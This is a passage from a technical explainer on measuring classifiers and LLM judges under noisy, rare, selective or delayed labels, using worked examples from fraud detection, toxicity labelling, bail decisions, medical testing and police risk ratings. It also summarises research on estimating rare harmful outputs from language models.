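Correct overall error rates can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used language models to label 1.25 million news comments and compared their labels with the majority votes of crowd raters. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged a reply that recommended an "awesome article" to "you", but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

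With Haiku's labels, toxicity seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, because replies deep in a conversation address other people more often. With the crowd's labels, it fell by 0.12 points. The textbook correction for known error rates made this worse, raising the slope from Haiku's labels to 2.02 points. The correction magnifies any existing slope because it assumes that mistakes are spread evenly through the data and only dilute the true pattern. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with high agreement, at a kappa of 0.9, could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65.

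A trusted sample can correct the slope, but a small random sample may give misleading margins of error. In Yue and Vance's simulations of several such patterns, the worst-case coverage of 95% intervals was 55% for PPI++ and 79% for a related method, design-based supervised learning. Coverage was low for patterns that depended heavily on a few comments in short threads, because a small uniform sample rarely includes those comments. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, gives such comments a higher, known chance of selection and then adjusts for the unequal chances. Its intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were about a quarter narrower than those from design-based supervised learning, and 1,000 labels were enough to reject Haiku's rising slope.

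### An error that every labeller shares

All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged too many comments containing "you". An evaluator who had only the models' labels might not have discovered this even after adding an eighth model or fitting a better Dawid-Skene model, because the labels alone don't show when the models share a mistake.

Suppose every labeller is meant to detect toxicity but detects rudeness instead, and the two coincide on 80% of a balanced set of comments. Each labeller detects rudeness with 90% accuracy, and their errors about rudeness are independent. Every covariance is then $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so the covariance formula gives each labeller an accuracy of 90%. That is correct for rudeness, but their accuracy for toxicity is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$. The check with a fourth labeller would not reveal the problem, and neither would the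 same check with a hundred, because their errors about rudeness are independent.

A trusted sample reveals the labellers' shared errors only if the people who check the sample don't make them too. Crowd raters who judged toxicity by tone would confirm the mistakes of labellers who did the same, and investigators who see only the details that a fraud model used may misclassify the same payments. Ten police officers could classify a set of burglary reports accurately and independently, but their answers would contain no information about unreported break-ins.

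## Sample and count when positives are rare

Even if a fraud team could get a correct label for any payment, it would have trouble measuring its classifier, because a random sample small enough to label might contain no fraud. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a prevalence of 0.1%, and the classifier has 90% recall and 99% specificity.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
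| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged payments are fraudulent, so the precision is 8.3%. A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but 1% of 99,900 genuine payments is eleven times the number of frauds that the classifier catches. The calculation is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{1 - \text{specificity}} \times \frac{\text{prevalence}}{1 - \text{prevalence}} = \frac{0.9}{0.01} \times \frac{1}{999} \approx \frac{1}{11}$$

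A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90, but they start at 1 to 999. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only to 9.1%. To reach a precision of 50% with recall still at 90%, the team would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.09%.

### Measures that hide low precision

Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was in the earlier payment example, because the classifier scores 99.0% and a rule that never flags anything scores 99.9%. The ROC curve also hides the problem, because it plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and neither depends on prevalence. If the curve were made of straight lines from this threshold's point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, the area under it would be 0.945, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve would be the same if half the payments were fraudulent, but the classifier's precision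 would then be 98.9%.

A precision-recall curve does show the difference. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that random guessing has a precision equal to the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a precision of 8.3% is therefore much better than guessing, even though most flags are wrong.

Fraud researchers often fix the false positive rate and report recall. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) does this for bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent. It fixes the rate at 5%, the limit banks usually set to avoid losing customers. This is a fair way to compare models, but at that rate even a model with perfect recall would have a precision of only 17%.

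The make-up of the test set can also inflate precision. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested a fraud system on 16,140 Coinbase payments. They kept all the confirmed fraud but only some of the genuine payments, which made the fraud rate 5.04%. If the team in the example kept all 100 frauds and one in 50 genuine payments, about 20 false positives would remain and precision would appear to be 82%. Counting each genuine payment 50 times would bring it back to 8.3%. Readers can't correct the *SR-Fraud* results in this way because company policy limited what Tan and colleagues could disclose about their sampling.

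### Looking for missed cases

The team can measure precision with fairly little work by checking flagged payments. Checking about 440 of the 1,089 would be enough for a margin of ±2 percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the 10 frauds among the 98,911 unflagged payments.

Suppose the team checks 1,000 random unflagged payments and finds no fraud. If a share $p$ of the unflagged payments were fraudulent, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^n$ for a sample of $n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

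$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. For the unflagged payments, the limit is 3 in 1,000, or about 297 missed frauds, so recall could be as low as 90 / (90 + 297) = 23%.

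A sample of 1,000 payments hardly distinguishes a good classifier from a mediocre one. If the classifier missed 10 frauds, the sample will contain none of them 90% of the time. If it missed 100, which would mean a recall of 47%, the sample will still contain none of them 36% of the time. To show that recall is at least 80%, the team would have to rule out more than about 22 missed frauds, which would take a sample of about 13,200 payments with no fraud in it. Even if the classifier missed only 10 frauds, a sample of that size would have a 76% chance of containing at least one, in which case the team would need a larger sample.

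One can also combine the result with a prior estimate of the fraud rate, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior. The uniform and Jeffreys priors, two common choices meant to express ignorance, give expected totals of about 99 and 49 missed frauds after the same clean sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real prior information in such cases, for example fraud rates from similar portfolios, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later decisions.

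### When reviewers' mistakes outnumber the positives

So far, the reviewers have made no mistakes. Suppose instead that a reviewer has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and labels a large random sample of all payments. The reviewer will report a fraud rate of

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 99.9\% = 1.09\%$$

which is eleven times the true rate. The check for missed frauds suffers too. A sample of 1,000 unflagged payments would produce about ten false alarms, and scaling these up would suggest nearly 1,000 missed frauds when there are 10.

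If the reviewer's error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence and gave the correction. Let $q$ be the reported rate, $r$ the reviewer's recall, $s$ the specificity and $\pi$ the true prevalence. Then

$$q = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

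With the figures above, this is 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, the right answer. But the numerator is the small difference between the reported rate of 1.089% and the false alarm rate of 1%, so a slight error in the assumed specificity can change the result completely.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.10% | 0.21% |
| 99.05% | 0.16% |
| 99.00% | 0.10% |
| 98.95% | 0.04% |
| 98.90% | −0.01% |

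The assumed recall matters far less, since lowering it to 80% only moves the estimate to 0.11%. To know the specificity to within ±0.05 percentage points, the team would need the reviewer's answers on about 150,000 payments that are certainly genuine, which is more payments than the whole dataset contains.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a real case in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. The specificity came from another study with only 32 women who did not have HIV, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives among the 32, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero. The usual variance formula reflects this:

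$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(r+s-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2\, r(1-r)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\, s(1-s)}{n_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the size of the main sample, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of known positives and known negatives used to measure the reviewer's errors. In the HIV example, the last term accounts for about 80% of the variance, and the standard error is 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate.

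Evaluators now use the same correction for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it along with an adaptive way to divide the checking between positives and negatives. In the payment example, the best split under the variance formula is about 330 known negatives for every known positive. Evaluators don't always have enough known negatives. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets corrected rates to zero when the reported rate is below 3.2%, the judge's false alarm rate as estimated from three mistakes on 94 cases. Such a zero means only that the judge's errors could explain everything it flagged.

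The correction also fails if the judge barely distinguishes the two classes, because $r + s - 1$ is then close to zero and the margin of error can grow sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A judge that never flags anything provides no information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transaction agents that found about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no correction could recover the true defect rate for that set.

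A second review of every reported positive is often more useful than a correction. If two reviewers with the error rates above made mistakes independently, they would both flag 0.091% of payments, close to the true 0.1%. But if half of the first reviewer's false alarms were payments that any reviewer would flag, they would both flag about 0.58%. The team could estimate the reviewers' error rates from how often they agree, but those estimates would rarely be precise enough here.

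### Sampling by score

Since the classifier's scores help predict fraud, the team can check more payments where fraud is likely. In stratified sampling, it divides the payments into bands by score, takes a random sample from each band, and weights each sampled payment by the number of payments in the band that it represents. The third column below shows the true number of frauds, which the team doesn't know.

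| Band | Payments | Frauds | Checked | Each counts as | Frauds found, in a typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 90 | 363 | 3 | 30 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 4 | 2 |
| All others | 94,911 | 2 | 1,000 | 95 | 0 |

The estimated number of frauds is 30 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 0 = 98, and the estimated recall is 90 / 98 = 92%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 30 / 32 = 94%. The difference is small here but would be large if the sample contained a fraud from the bottom band. The 2,363 checks found 32 frauds, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would contain two or three.

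By the rule of three, the bottom band could still hold about 285 frauds, so the lower limit on recall has hardly moved. There is also a 2% chance that the sample includes one of the band's two frauds, which would count as 95 frauds and lower the estimated recall to 47%. Stratification uses the scores well, but it can't prove that payments with low scores are legitimate.

The right sample sizes depend on what the team wants to know. To estimate the total number of frauds most efficiently, the team should sample each band in proportion to $N\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $N$ is the number of payments in the band and $p$ is the share that are fraudulent. In this example, about a third of the checks should go to the flagged payments, a fifth to the middle band and nearly half to the bottom band. The team has to guess each $p$, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot finds no fraud in the bottom band,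 the formula would assign that band no further checks, so the team should set a minimum. To show that a band contains at most $M$ frauds, the team needs to check about $3N/M$ of its payments and find no fraud. Ruling out more than 20 frauds in the bottom band would take 14,200 such checks.

Importance sampling gives each payment its own chance of selection. A payment chosen with probability $q_i$ counts as $1/q_i$ payments, so the estimated number of frauds is

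$$\hat T = \sum_{i \text{ checked}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right total as long as every fraud has some chance of selection. A fraud with a chance of 1 in 10,000 will usually be absent, which makes the estimate too low, and will occasionally appear and add 10,000 to the total. Setting a minimum chance for every payment limits the damage. The same weights allow an evaluator to use unequal chances in random audits of live decisions.

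*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms et al., 2021) uses importance sampling to estimate the F1 score of image classifiers for categories that make up 0.1% of the data or less. F1 combines precision and recall as $2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)$, and is 15% for the fraud classifier. An unflagged case affects F1 only if it is positive, and sampling is most efficient when the case's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its probability of being positive. An unflagged case with a 1% probability of being positive should therefore be ten times as likely to be selected as one with a 0.01% probability.

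This rule needs scores that can be read as probabilities, so the method calibrates the scores during sampling, using the labels collected so far. It estimated F1 with a variance of 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 0.07) from as few as 100 labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 would contain no positives about 90% of the time. Labelling only the highest-scoring cases would find positives with even fewer labels, but it would overestimate recall because positives with low scores would never enter the sample.

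### Rare failures of language models

When the rare event is a harmful answer from a language model, the evaluator can generate as many answers as the budget allows. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once in its most predictable way. When it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

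A judge model identified the harmful answers, so the second figure, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, is sensitive to false alarms. If a judge with a specificity of 99.99% made independent mistakes, it would wrongly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on certain requests, which would make the effect smaller. Still, the share is much less reliable than the rate of harmful answers per request, and Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation.

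To estimate that rate with fewer samples, they used a less safe version of each model, which gives harmful answers more often. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it gets a weight of one hundredth in the count. This method matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Brute-force sampling can't confirm much lower estimates, because finding no harmful answers in 10,000 is compatible with any rate up to 3 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the method fails. If the altered model rarely produces one of the original's kinds of harmful answer, the estimate can fall towards zero or depend on a few answers with very large weights.

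Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altering the model. Their method resembles stratified sampling, but it redistributes the effort while the model is still writing:

1. The model starts many answers to the same prompt, each with an equal share of the total probability.
2. At set points, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in the rare event.
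3. It gives every group about the same number of continuations, copying answers in small groups and dropping some in large ones.
4. The continuations in each group share that group's probability equally, so the total stays at 1.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky. The method continues 500 copies of these in total, each with a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002, and 500 of the others, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 50 of the risky continuations and none of the others are harmful, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to observe ten cases of an event that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

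An unbiased method can still return zero most of the time, and users may mistake those zeros for safety. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Their method splits a rare event into stages, so a one in a million chance might become six stages that each have a one in ten chance. They scored this and other methods with a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero and can treat underestimates as worse than overestimates. Their method often did best when the two errors counted about equally. When the penalty was much larger for underestimates, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An evaluator should therefore decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

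These estimates apply only to the prompts the evaluator chose. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the harm rate often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. They could predict the worst rates in a held-out set of rewordings, but they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both sets. Real users may make requests unlike those in either set.

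### Planted positives

Evaluators can also create positives instead of searching for them. A payment company can send simulated frauds through its system. A developer can insert a factual error into a good answer and check whether the reward model still scores the original higher. A police force can file invented burglary reports to test its recording system, although this tests only the steps after a victim calls.

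Suppose the fraud classifier flags 190 of 200 planted frauds, a recall of 95% with a margin of ±3 points. If half of real frauds resemble the planted ones and the classifier catches only 30% of the other half, its real recall is 62.5%. Planting 2,000 frauds would shrink the margin to ±1 point around the same wrong figure. People who design planted frauds usually copy already-detected schemes, which are probably the ones the classifier learned from. Planted frauds can also share an accidental feature, such as a round amount or a new account, that makes them easy to recognise.

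Edwards and colleagues state that error rates from one set of cases can be used on another only if the rates are the same in both. More data from the first set can't establish this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) measured a scorer's error rates on 288 cases and applied them to a separate set of 300. The paper notes that a larger first set would have narrowed the margin of error, but that the evaluators would still have had to assume the rates were the same in both sets.

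OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, a detector with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity would have a precision of about 8%. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on difficult conversations selected to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates on these conversations do not represent error rates in normal traffic.

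Even the improvement from one model to the next can differ between difficult conversations and real traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped from 73% to 8% after an update, a reduction of 89%. The company estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic. For self-harm and suicide, the reductions were much closer, at 61% on difficult conversations and 65% in real traffic.

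Planted cases are more informative when the classifier misses them than when it catches them. If it misses close copies of frauds that the company has already seen, it will probably miss similar ones in real traffic. A company can also use planted cases to measure its reviewers, by mixing payments with known answers into their normal queues, without marking them, and counting the mistakes. It should keep the planted frauds rare, because a reviewer who finds fraud in every tenth payment may look more carefully than one who finds it in every thousandth.

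## Account for outcomes that decisions hide or delay

A company knows that a payment is fraudulent if it planted the fraud itself, but it seldom learns whether a real payment it blocked was fraudulent. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court cannot observe whether that person would have missed a court date. On streets without patrols, police have no record of offences that only a passing officer would have noticed. The labels in all three settings are selective, because they exist only where somebody approved the payment, released the defendant or sent the patrol.

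The gap matters most when an evaluator wants to change those decisions. D’Amour (2025) describes the core problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. For example, a new fraud model can do well on payments that the old model approved but badly on those it blocked.

### Unseen and prevented outcomes

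Some missing outcomes exist and could still come to light. Others never happened, because the decision prevented them.

| Decision | Fact that exists, whether or not anyone records it | Outcome that the decision can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A company blocks a payment | Somebody used the card without permission | The cardholder disputes the charge |
| A bank refuses a loan | The applicant forged a payslip | The borrower defaults |
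| A judge detains a defendant | The defendant committed the offence charged | The defendant misses a court date |
| Police patrol one street and not another | An unreported offence on the street without a patrol | An offence on the patrolled street |
| A filter withholds a chatbot's answer | The answer contained dangerous advice | The user follows the advice |

An evaluator can recover some hidden facts by telephoning a cardholder, checking a payslip or reading a withheld answer. But checking cannot establish whether a particular detained defendant would have come to court if released. The evaluator can only estimate that from other people's outcomes, which requires assumptions.

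*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients who survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another organ had failed. Earlier researchers often labelled such patients as having a bad outcome, which mostly trains a model to predict when doctors will stop treatment. This study instead used estimates of the chance of recovery from three to five experts per patient, and scored the models separately on known outcomes and on agreement with the experts. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could differ substantially in the probabilities they gave to the unknown ones. The experts' estimates may also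 be wrong, which is a good reason to keep the two scores separate.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for an account. It blocks 100 and approves 900, of which 9 prove fraudulent. If $x$ is the unknown number of frauds among the blocked applications, then

$$\text{fraud rate} = \frac{9 + x}{1000}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{x}{100}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{x}{x + 9}$$

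Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 100, the fraud rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%, the recall between 0 and 92%, and the precision between 0 and 100%. Only the specificity is fairly well known, at 90% or more, because most genuine applications were approved. A million applications in the same proportions would give the same ranges, because the uncertainty comes from the missing labels, not the sample size. Approving a few randomly chosen high-scoring applications would narrow the ranges most directly, but existing records can sometimes narrow them without that.

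A comparison between two models can be more certain than the estimates for each one. Suppose models A and B would both block the same 100 applications again. Each would also flag 30 of the 900 approved applications, including 6 of the 9 known frauds for A and 3 for B. A's recall is then between 67% and 97%, and B's is between 33% and 94%. Although these ranges overlap, A catches three more frauds than B however many frauds, $x$, are among the blocked applications. An evaluator should therefore compare the models under the same assumed hidden labels, and not just check whether their ranges overlap.

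Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to fairness. They ask whether another algorithm could improve on the one in use, judged by its error rate in each of two groups and by how similar the groups' rates of receiving each decision are. The second measure needs no outcome labels. When the data show that the current algorithm is not among the best available, they can construct a single replacement that lowers both groups' error rates without making the decisions less equal, whatever the hidden labels are. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness can usually be estimated only as a range, and narrowing it to a single answer requires the same assumptions as imputation and reweighting.

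### Imputation and reweighting

Imputation fills in the hidden outcomes using similar cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applications came from a new device. The company approved 75 of these, and 6 of the 75 proved fraudulent. It approved 825 of the other 850, and 3 of the 825 proved fraudulent.

| | Approved | Frauds found | Fraud rate | Blocked | Imputed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
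| New device | 75 | 6 | 8% | 75 | 6.0 |
| Known device | 825 | 3 | 0.36% | 25 | 0.1 |

This gives an $x$ of about 6.1, a fraud rate of 1.5% and a recall of 40%. Reweighting gives the same total by giving each approved application extra weight to represent similar blocked ones. The company approved half of the new-device applications, so each fraud among those approved counts twice, and each approved known-device fraud counts 850/825 times. Researchers often combine a model of the outcomes with a model of the decisions, which protects against a mistake in one of the two.

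Both calculations assume that no unrecorded reason influenced the decision. If investigators blocked the new-device applications with strange-looking documents and didn't record why, the blocked applications are worse than the approved ones. The true $x$ might then be 60, and the recall 87%. Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that the available data don't allow a direct test of this assumption.

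The methods also need every kind of case to have some chance of a label, which can be partly checked in the data. An automatic rule that blocks every application with a score above 0.8 breaks this requirement, because it leaves no approved applications above 0.8 to learn from. Investigators who always agree about some kind of case create the same gap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often cannot handle selective labels even when the data include every reason for the decisions.

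A classifier's results on tested patients can be badly misleading when doctors chose whom to test using information the classifier lacks. Doctors look for blocked heart arteries by threading a tube into them. They choose whom to test partly from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and partly from symptoms and blood results. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG models on tested patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among tested patients, the area under the ROC curve was 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, they checked the scores against serious heart problems or death in the next 30 days, which the hospital recorded for everyone. The area in that group was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

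The mechanism is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of patients have a form of heart disease that never shows on an ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90% of those with this disease, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the rest. The share of tested patients who have the disease is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 49\%$$

Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG, so the share with the disease stays at 5% among those tested. The share is higher among tested patients with a normal ECG, so a model trained on tested patients will link a normal ECG to a higher risk of the disease. Among untested patients with a normal ECG, only 0.6% have the disease.

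The study measured different outcomes for tested and untested patients, which could explain some of the drop. But on the same 30-day outcome, models trained at another hospital on forms of disease that show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. The change of outcome cannot explain that difference.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

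When cases reach decision-makers roughly at random, an evaluator can compare lenient decision-makers with strict ones. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced a method called contraction, which works even if judges act on information that isn't in the file. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss one.

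1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk and detain the riskiest 100, which leaves 800 released, as under the strict judge.
3. Remove the missed court dates of those 100. If 50 of them missed one, 130 remain.
4. Compare this with the strict judge's 150.

At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to 13% fewer missed court dates. The evaluator did not have to guess what any detained defendant would have done. However, the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained in this calculation, so it tests the algorithm as an addition to that judge's decisions. The calculation also cannot assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

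When judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, they have to predict what that person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied these decisions in the United States, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In a simulated policy, using an algorithm's rankings reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

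Contraction alone can't support the 41.9% reduction in jailing, because the algorithm would have to release many people whom judges detained, and nobody observed what they would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore combined several strategies, and they describe the gains as potential. Judges may also care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge who accepts more missed court dates to prevent violence would look like a poor predictor of missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

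The same variation can narrow the bounds for the fraud system. Suppose a strict investigator made the decisions above, and a lenient one received another 1,000 applications at random, blocked only 20, and later learned that 25 of the 980 approved ones were fraudulent. The lenient investigator's applications contain between 25 and 45 frauds. Random assignment should give both investigators about the same number, so the strict one blocked between 16 and 36 frauds (25 − 9 and 45 − 9). The strict investigator's recall is then between 64% and 80%, compared with 0 to 92% before. Chance differences between the two sets of applications would widen this range considerably because there are so few frauds.

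Many systems don't allow such a comparison. A system that applies one automatic threshold has no more lenient decisions to compare against, and police forces don't send out patrols at random.

### Limits on how different the hidden cases are

An evaluator who can't rule out hidden reasons can still limit how much they are allowed to matter. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a limit on odds. If $p_1$ is the rate of positives among labelled cases of some kind and $p_0$ is the rate among unlabelled cases of the same kind, the limit $\Gamma$ requires

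$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{p_0/(1-p_0)}{p_1/(1-p_1)} \le \Gamma$$

When $\Gamma = 1$, hidden and labelled cases have the same rate, as imputation assumes. The ranges below assume that all 1,000 applications are of one kind and that 1% of the approved ones are fraudulent.

| Limit $\Gamma$ | Frauds among the 100 blocked | Overall fraud rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.95% to 1.1% | 5% to 18% |
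| 10 | 0.1 to 9 | 0.91% to 1.8% | 1% to 50% |
| 100 | 0 to 50 | 0.9% to 5.9% | 0 to 85% |
| None | 0 to 100 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 0 to 92% |

$\Gamma$ can't be estimated from the records, so choosing it requires knowledge of how people made the decisions, or extra labels. A fraud team that believes its system works would expect far more fraud among blocked applications than among approved ones, so a limit of 2 would make little sense here. Splitting the applications by device, country and amount would explain part of the difference, and $\Gamma$ would then only have to cover the rest. Reporting the value of $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion changes often helps. For example, someone who accepts a limit of 10 can't claim that this system catches more than about half of all fraud.

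Mansouri studies tail risk, the average loss among the worst-predicted cases. Hidden cases can matter even more for this measure, since they may include a model's largest errors. Suppose a quarter of all cases have labels, half of them positive. One model always predicts "negative" and another always predicts "positive", so each is wrong on half the labelled cases. If every hidden case is negative, the error rate among the worst-predicted half of all cases is 25% for the first model and 100% for the second. If every hidden case is positive, the figures swap. The labelled cases fit either result, so they can't show which model is safer.

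A hidden label that would barely change the loss either way is not worth obtaining, even if the outcome is very uncertain. In experiments that concealed known loan repayments, Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden labels, starting with those that could reduce the uncertainty most. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about losses above a fixed level, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random. The calculation treats the information from the recovered labels as exact, but a small real sample would leave some error.

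### When a prediction changes the outcome

Police in England and Wales complete a 28-item questionnaire called DASH for every domestic abuse case they attend, then rate the case as standard, medium or high risk. High-risk cases receive protective services. If the protection works, the predicted violence does not happen, and the officer's correct prediction appears in the data as a false alarm.

Suppose officers rate 100 cases as high risk, and 40 of these would lead to serious repeat abuse without protection. If protection prevents 30, the records contain only 10, and the officers' precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%. If another 60 serious repeats occur among cases they rated lower, their recall appears to be 14% (10 of 70) instead of 40% (40 of 100).

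In a talk titled *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger (2024) presented data on about 154,000 incidents of abuse between male and female partners in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019. The outcome to be predicted was another call to the police within 12 months that involved serious violence or a sexual offence. Before any correction, the area under the ROC curve for officers' ratings was 0.515, barely better than guessing, and officers had rated only 11% of the cases that led to a serious repeat as high risk. A statistical model based on police records reached an area of up to 0.64.

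Officers don't attend incidents at random, so Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier could not compare lenient and strict decision-makers in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (2026). They instead used causal forests, a machine-learning method that estimates how the effect of an intervention varies between cases, and from these estimates reconstructed what would have happened without the intervention. As expected, the reconstructed data contained more true positives and fewer false positives, but officers' skill still seemed fairly low. In some cases, they report, it was lower than chance would produce.

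The correction may change so little partly because the protection prevents little. In the 2024 figures, the intervention for high-risk cases reduced serious repeats by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, which Grogger treats as no effect. At that rate, it would make only about one in 140 high-risk ratings look wrong when they were right. Pressing charges reduced serious repeats by about five percentage points, or 40% of the usual rate. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern.

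These effects depend on the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded details, police intervened more or less at random. If officers chose cases that were worse in ways they did not record, the protection may prevent more violence than it seems to. The data also leave out repeat violence that nobody reported to the police, as the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, points out. If protective services encourage victims to call again, violence could fall while the number of reports stayed the same.

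### Labels that arrive late

Even when a decision doesn't hide the outcome, the label arrives late because disputes and investigations take time. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), He and Loh, who work on fraud at the Southeast Asian platform Grab, put the delay for reliable labels at weeks to months.

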